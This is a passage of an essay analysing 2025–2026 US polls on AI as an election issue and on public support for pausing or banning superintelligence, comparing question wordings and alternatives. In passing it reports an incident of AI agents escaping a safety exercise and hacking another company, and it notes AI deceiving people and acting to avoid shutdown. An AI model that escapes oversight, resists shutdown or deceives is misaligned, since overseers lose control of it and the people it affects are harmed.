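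That means roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters made it a priority. Jain's headline, that these voters "don't care", is still too strong, because they may think the disaster is decades away or that no candidate could prevent it, and so put immediate problems such as paying rent first.

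Rethink Priorities found something similar in 2023, when 72% of Americans said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Daily worry was more strongly associated with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction. One explanation is that people can picture losing a job and can do something about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* adds that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. It reports that, in message tests on 1,063 people, concern about AI rose when the messages were about unemployment or damage to relationships and mental health.

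By the autumn AI had become an election issue, though a secondary one. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8–12 October, in which 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the war with Iran 64%. The 35% doesn't show a jump from The Argument's 6%, because AP-NORC's respondents could name many issues.

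Other issues also led in polls closer to the vote. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters on election day called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues. Voters who named AI may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction.

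The best reply is that how much people care about an issue can change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in respondents' own area rose from 49% in February–March 2026 to 61% in June–July. Most respondents answered both surveys, so the rise came largely from the same people changing their minds. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not rise over the same months (42%, then 39%). According to EconoTimes, Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that public acceptance of AI is tested when it takes up a physical location.

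Extinction isn't tied to a particular place, and voters can't see a small local version of it first. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care.

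## Whether people want superintelligence stopped

Few voters rank AI among their top issues, but they may still hold firm views about it. In polls, most Americans say they want some kind of restraint on advanced AI, though it is much harder to tell how much. Since autumn 2025, the share who would halt the most advanced AI, at least for a while, has ranged from 21% to 82%, depending mostly on the other options offered.

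### FLI's poll of 2025

Bryson Gillette ran the fullest poll on the subject for FLI from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Its 2,000 respondents read descriptions of what expert-level and superhuman AI would be able to do. Expert-level AI could run a scientific project from start to finish, diagnose illness as well as a specialist and carry out a company's plans over several years. Superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations, invent new technologies and design still better AI.

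Respondents also rated reasons for and against building each kind of AI. For superhuman AI, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought potential human extinction was a good reason not to. At least 33% must have accepted both reasons, which is sensible, since people also see good reasons for and against having a risky operation.

30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette classed 16% as "ambiguous" and another 16% as "bought in", meaning they would let development go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The remaining 4% or so presumably had no opinion. People were less wary of expert-level AI: 17% would never allow it, and 40% would allow it only after developers had proved it safe.

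Respondents also rated several approaches to advanced AI separately. According to FLI, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it, while 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. But respondents could support several approaches, even conflicting ones. "Regulation like software" was at least as popular as the pause, even though software companies can usually release a product without prior approval. Among people who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was their most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. The 73% and 64% therefore probably reflect how many people found each approach reasonable rather than how many preferred it to the others.

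Most respondents (67%) expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 49% expected this within five years. Only 23% expected technical limits or the government to prevent it. Since 64% wanted it held back, at least 31% both wanted it held back and expected it to be developed. Some of them may have expected developers to make it safe first, but the most common expectation was development with minimal safeguards.

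Respondents most wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national regulators close behind. The companies came fourth.

FLI also reports that people who know more about AI want tighter controls. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI held back, compared with 49% of low scorers. This is evidence against the view that only people who know little about AI fear it. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. Those answers are correct, but pessimists could have guessed them, so the score partly measures alarm. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced were more open to letting the companies go ahead.

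### Do 95% oppose a race?

Hardin quotes Max Tegmark's figure of 95% against a race to superintelligence. To get that figure, one has to add to the 64% who want superhuman AI held back the ambiguous 16%, the roughly 4% without an opinion, and about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes. That last group may not want a race as such, but normal business leads to one when several rich companies are pursuing the same product.

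FLI describes the other 5% as supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". A company could reasonably answer that normal business is the status quo, in which case 16% support it, still a small minority. The figure the answers support is 64%, which FLI also publishes and could have used as its slogan.

Even the 64% figure combines two groups who want different things. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that FLI funds the outlet's publisher, reports the 30% and the 34% separately. The separate figures are more informative because the 34% would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions. Together with undecided and supportive respondents, they make up the about 66% of adults who did not choose "never".

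### An older wish to slow down

The first polls already showed a general wish for restraint. In April 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on how it framed the question, and 19% to 23% would oppose one. That summer, 72% of voters told AIPI they preferred to slow AI down (Public Citizen, 2026). The Sentience Institute also found support for slowing AI. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* attributes such concern partly to science fiction and the media and partly to the bad behaviour of existing AI systems.

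Opinion on this doesn't seem to have changed much in three years of rapid progress. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February 2026, while 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were unsure. The question differs from AIPI's, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

Wanting AI to slow down is vague, though. Public Citizen also lists an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. A person can believe both, but someone who thinks people need to keep up may just want time to learn the tools.

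### The Sanders bill and the polls of autumn 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says the announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another company. Within a week, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress had polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed, with support at 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

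The proposal combined a temporary pause on advanced AI, lasting until a new federal regulator had set rules, with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Respondents could give only one answer covering both, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either one alone. Common Dreams doesn't name the poll's sponsor and only paraphrases the question, so it is unclear how much respondents heard about the arguments against the proposal. They were also judging an outline, since Sanders and Casar didn't unveil the bill until 23 September. The bill included a new government department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

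Support for a pause was lower in Politico's poll the following week, with 48% wanting a pause and 31% wanting development to continue. The Anthropic researcher's resignation and the warnings that followed came between the two polls, so support should have risen if alarm were driving the answers. Politico polled all adults rather than likely voters, and the proposals differed too, so the lower figure doesn't show that the warnings backfired. But it suggests that how a pollster puts the question can affect the answers more than a week of frightening news.

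At the end of September, Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters, this time defining superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Because the question asked about companies, the 58% could include people who would trust an international laboratory with superintelligence but not a business.

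### What happens when there is a milder option

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran the clearest test of how much the alternatives matter. It offered 1,007 likely voters almost exactly the same ban twice, with a different alternative each time (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", until further research had proved such systems safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails.

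Two-thirds of the ban's support therefore disappeared once people had a middle option. Support for banning data centers also fell. AIPI found that 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was one without AI rules, but 38% would if the alternative was one with guardrails.

A supporter of a ban could fairly complain that AIPI's wording made the guardrails sound too effective. AIPI described them as compulsory measures against extreme risks, which would have to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and keep AI under human control. Anyone who thought such measures would work had little reason to choose a ban, but experts disagree about whether they would. AIPI's ban was also much broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it covered every system more powerful than those of June 2026. Some people who rejected it might still have supported a ban on superintelligence alone.

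The Quinnipiac University Poll found a similar preference for a middle option in September, when it gave adults four choices for what US companies should do. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down their development of powerful AI, while 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News also reported that month, in a headline, that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

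People often avoid the extremes of a scale, so a four-option question may understate support for stopping. A question that offers only one proposal probably overstates that support, because saying yes is the easiest way to express unease.

| Poll | What people could choose | Alternative | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Develop it once safe, and other options | 30% |
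| Future of Life Institute, same poll | Immediate pause until proven safe | None | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Guardrails | 21% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | None | 68% |
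| Politico, September 2026 | Pause | Continue | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, and two other options | 30% |

### "Until it is safe"

The most popular proposals for restraint include a condition. In AIPI's June poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they ...", and 8% disagreed. A lopsided result was likely, because disagreeing meant saying that companies should build these systems without showing that they can control them.

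A stricter condition gets less support. In February 2026, FLI asked 1,004 likely voters whether to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) shows that 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. Four other principles in the same group, such as requiring a way to shut powerful systems down, got between 76% and 85% support. Most of the difference came from people who were unsure about the prohibition rather than against it.

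People who would disagree later can also support the same condition now. One voter may expect proof of safety within two years and another may expect it never to come, but today both can say "not until it's safe". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed FLI's call for a prohibition, said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that view, the 34% in FLI's poll fully support FLI's position, and the dispute with AIPI over bans and guardrails is partly about what to call a very demanding safety test.

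### Describing the danger first

Many of these questions came after alarming ones. In AIPI's toplines, the question about AI smarter than humans comes directly after a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful systems, and after several questions that mention bioweapons or cyberattacks. In FLI's February poll, voters read six pairs of arguments about AI before the question about the prohibition. This must have made some people more cautious.

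A question's introduction probably has a modest effect on the answers. YouGov's different framings of the pause in 2023 changed support by only 3 points, and its extinction question got the same result with and without an alarming lead-in. Adding guardrails as an answer option to AIPI's question changed support for the ban by 42 points. When one poll finds much higher support than another, the answer options are therefore more likely to explain the gap than the introduction.

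### China and lost benefits

Opponents of a halt say it would hand the lead to China, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown for that reason. When pollsters put this argument to voters, most still prefer caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In an earlier AIPI poll, according to the news site Todayville, 75% of both Republicans and Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

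However, "careful" is a flattering word, and a country can be careful and still stay ahead. In June 2026, AIPI asked a tougher question about whether the US should work with other countries on shared safety standards. Respondents read opponents' warning that such agreements could slow the US down while "adversaries like China" carried on without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the idea and 26% opposed it, while Republicans supported it 49% to 33%. Respondents supported a formal safety review at home 65% to 19%, even after reading critics' argument about red tape and slower innovation. Some of the 10-point difference in support may come from dislike of international agreements, so it is unclear how much comes from concern about China.

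In the October poll that AP reported, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. This weakens the argument that Americans would accept the danger in order to compete with China, but it doesn't show whether they would support a halt that China ignored.

Fewer people support restraining AI when the lost benefits are mentioned, but they are usually still a majority. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation but still favoured regulation.

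One survey did not find a majority opposed to creating AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. That is a notable level of disagreement, because people tend to agree with survey statements. But the question was about the morality of AI in general, much of which people already use and like, so the result is weak evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

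### Is there a majority under every wording?

Campaigners can answer most of these criticisms by saying that there is always a majority, even though its size varies. AIPI makes this argument about federal oversight. Across eight questions in its June poll, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, and supporters always outnumbered opponents by at least 5 to 2. AIPI didn't count its question on international standards, which fell below both minimums, presumably because it wasn't about federal oversight.

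Campaigners are very nearly right that the public wants restraint, if restraint means rules or a slower pace. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The main exception is Politico's poll, where 48% supported a pause, well ahead of the alternative but short of a majority.

They are wrong if restraint means stopping. Most people support a halt when they judge it on its own or when the only alternative is no regulation, but only 21% to 30% choose it when guardrails or a slowdown are also options. FLI's position depends on which of these questions most resembles the choice Congress will face.

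Changing the wording of the question reduces support for a ban more than it raises support for the companies' position. Continuing as now, or with minimal rules, was the choice of 31% in Politico's poll, 25% in Rutgers' and 17% in AIPI's, where the alternative was a ban. Republicans were only slightly more likely to choose no regulation in the AIPI question, at 24%, while 56% of them chose to make more powerful AI illegal for the time being.
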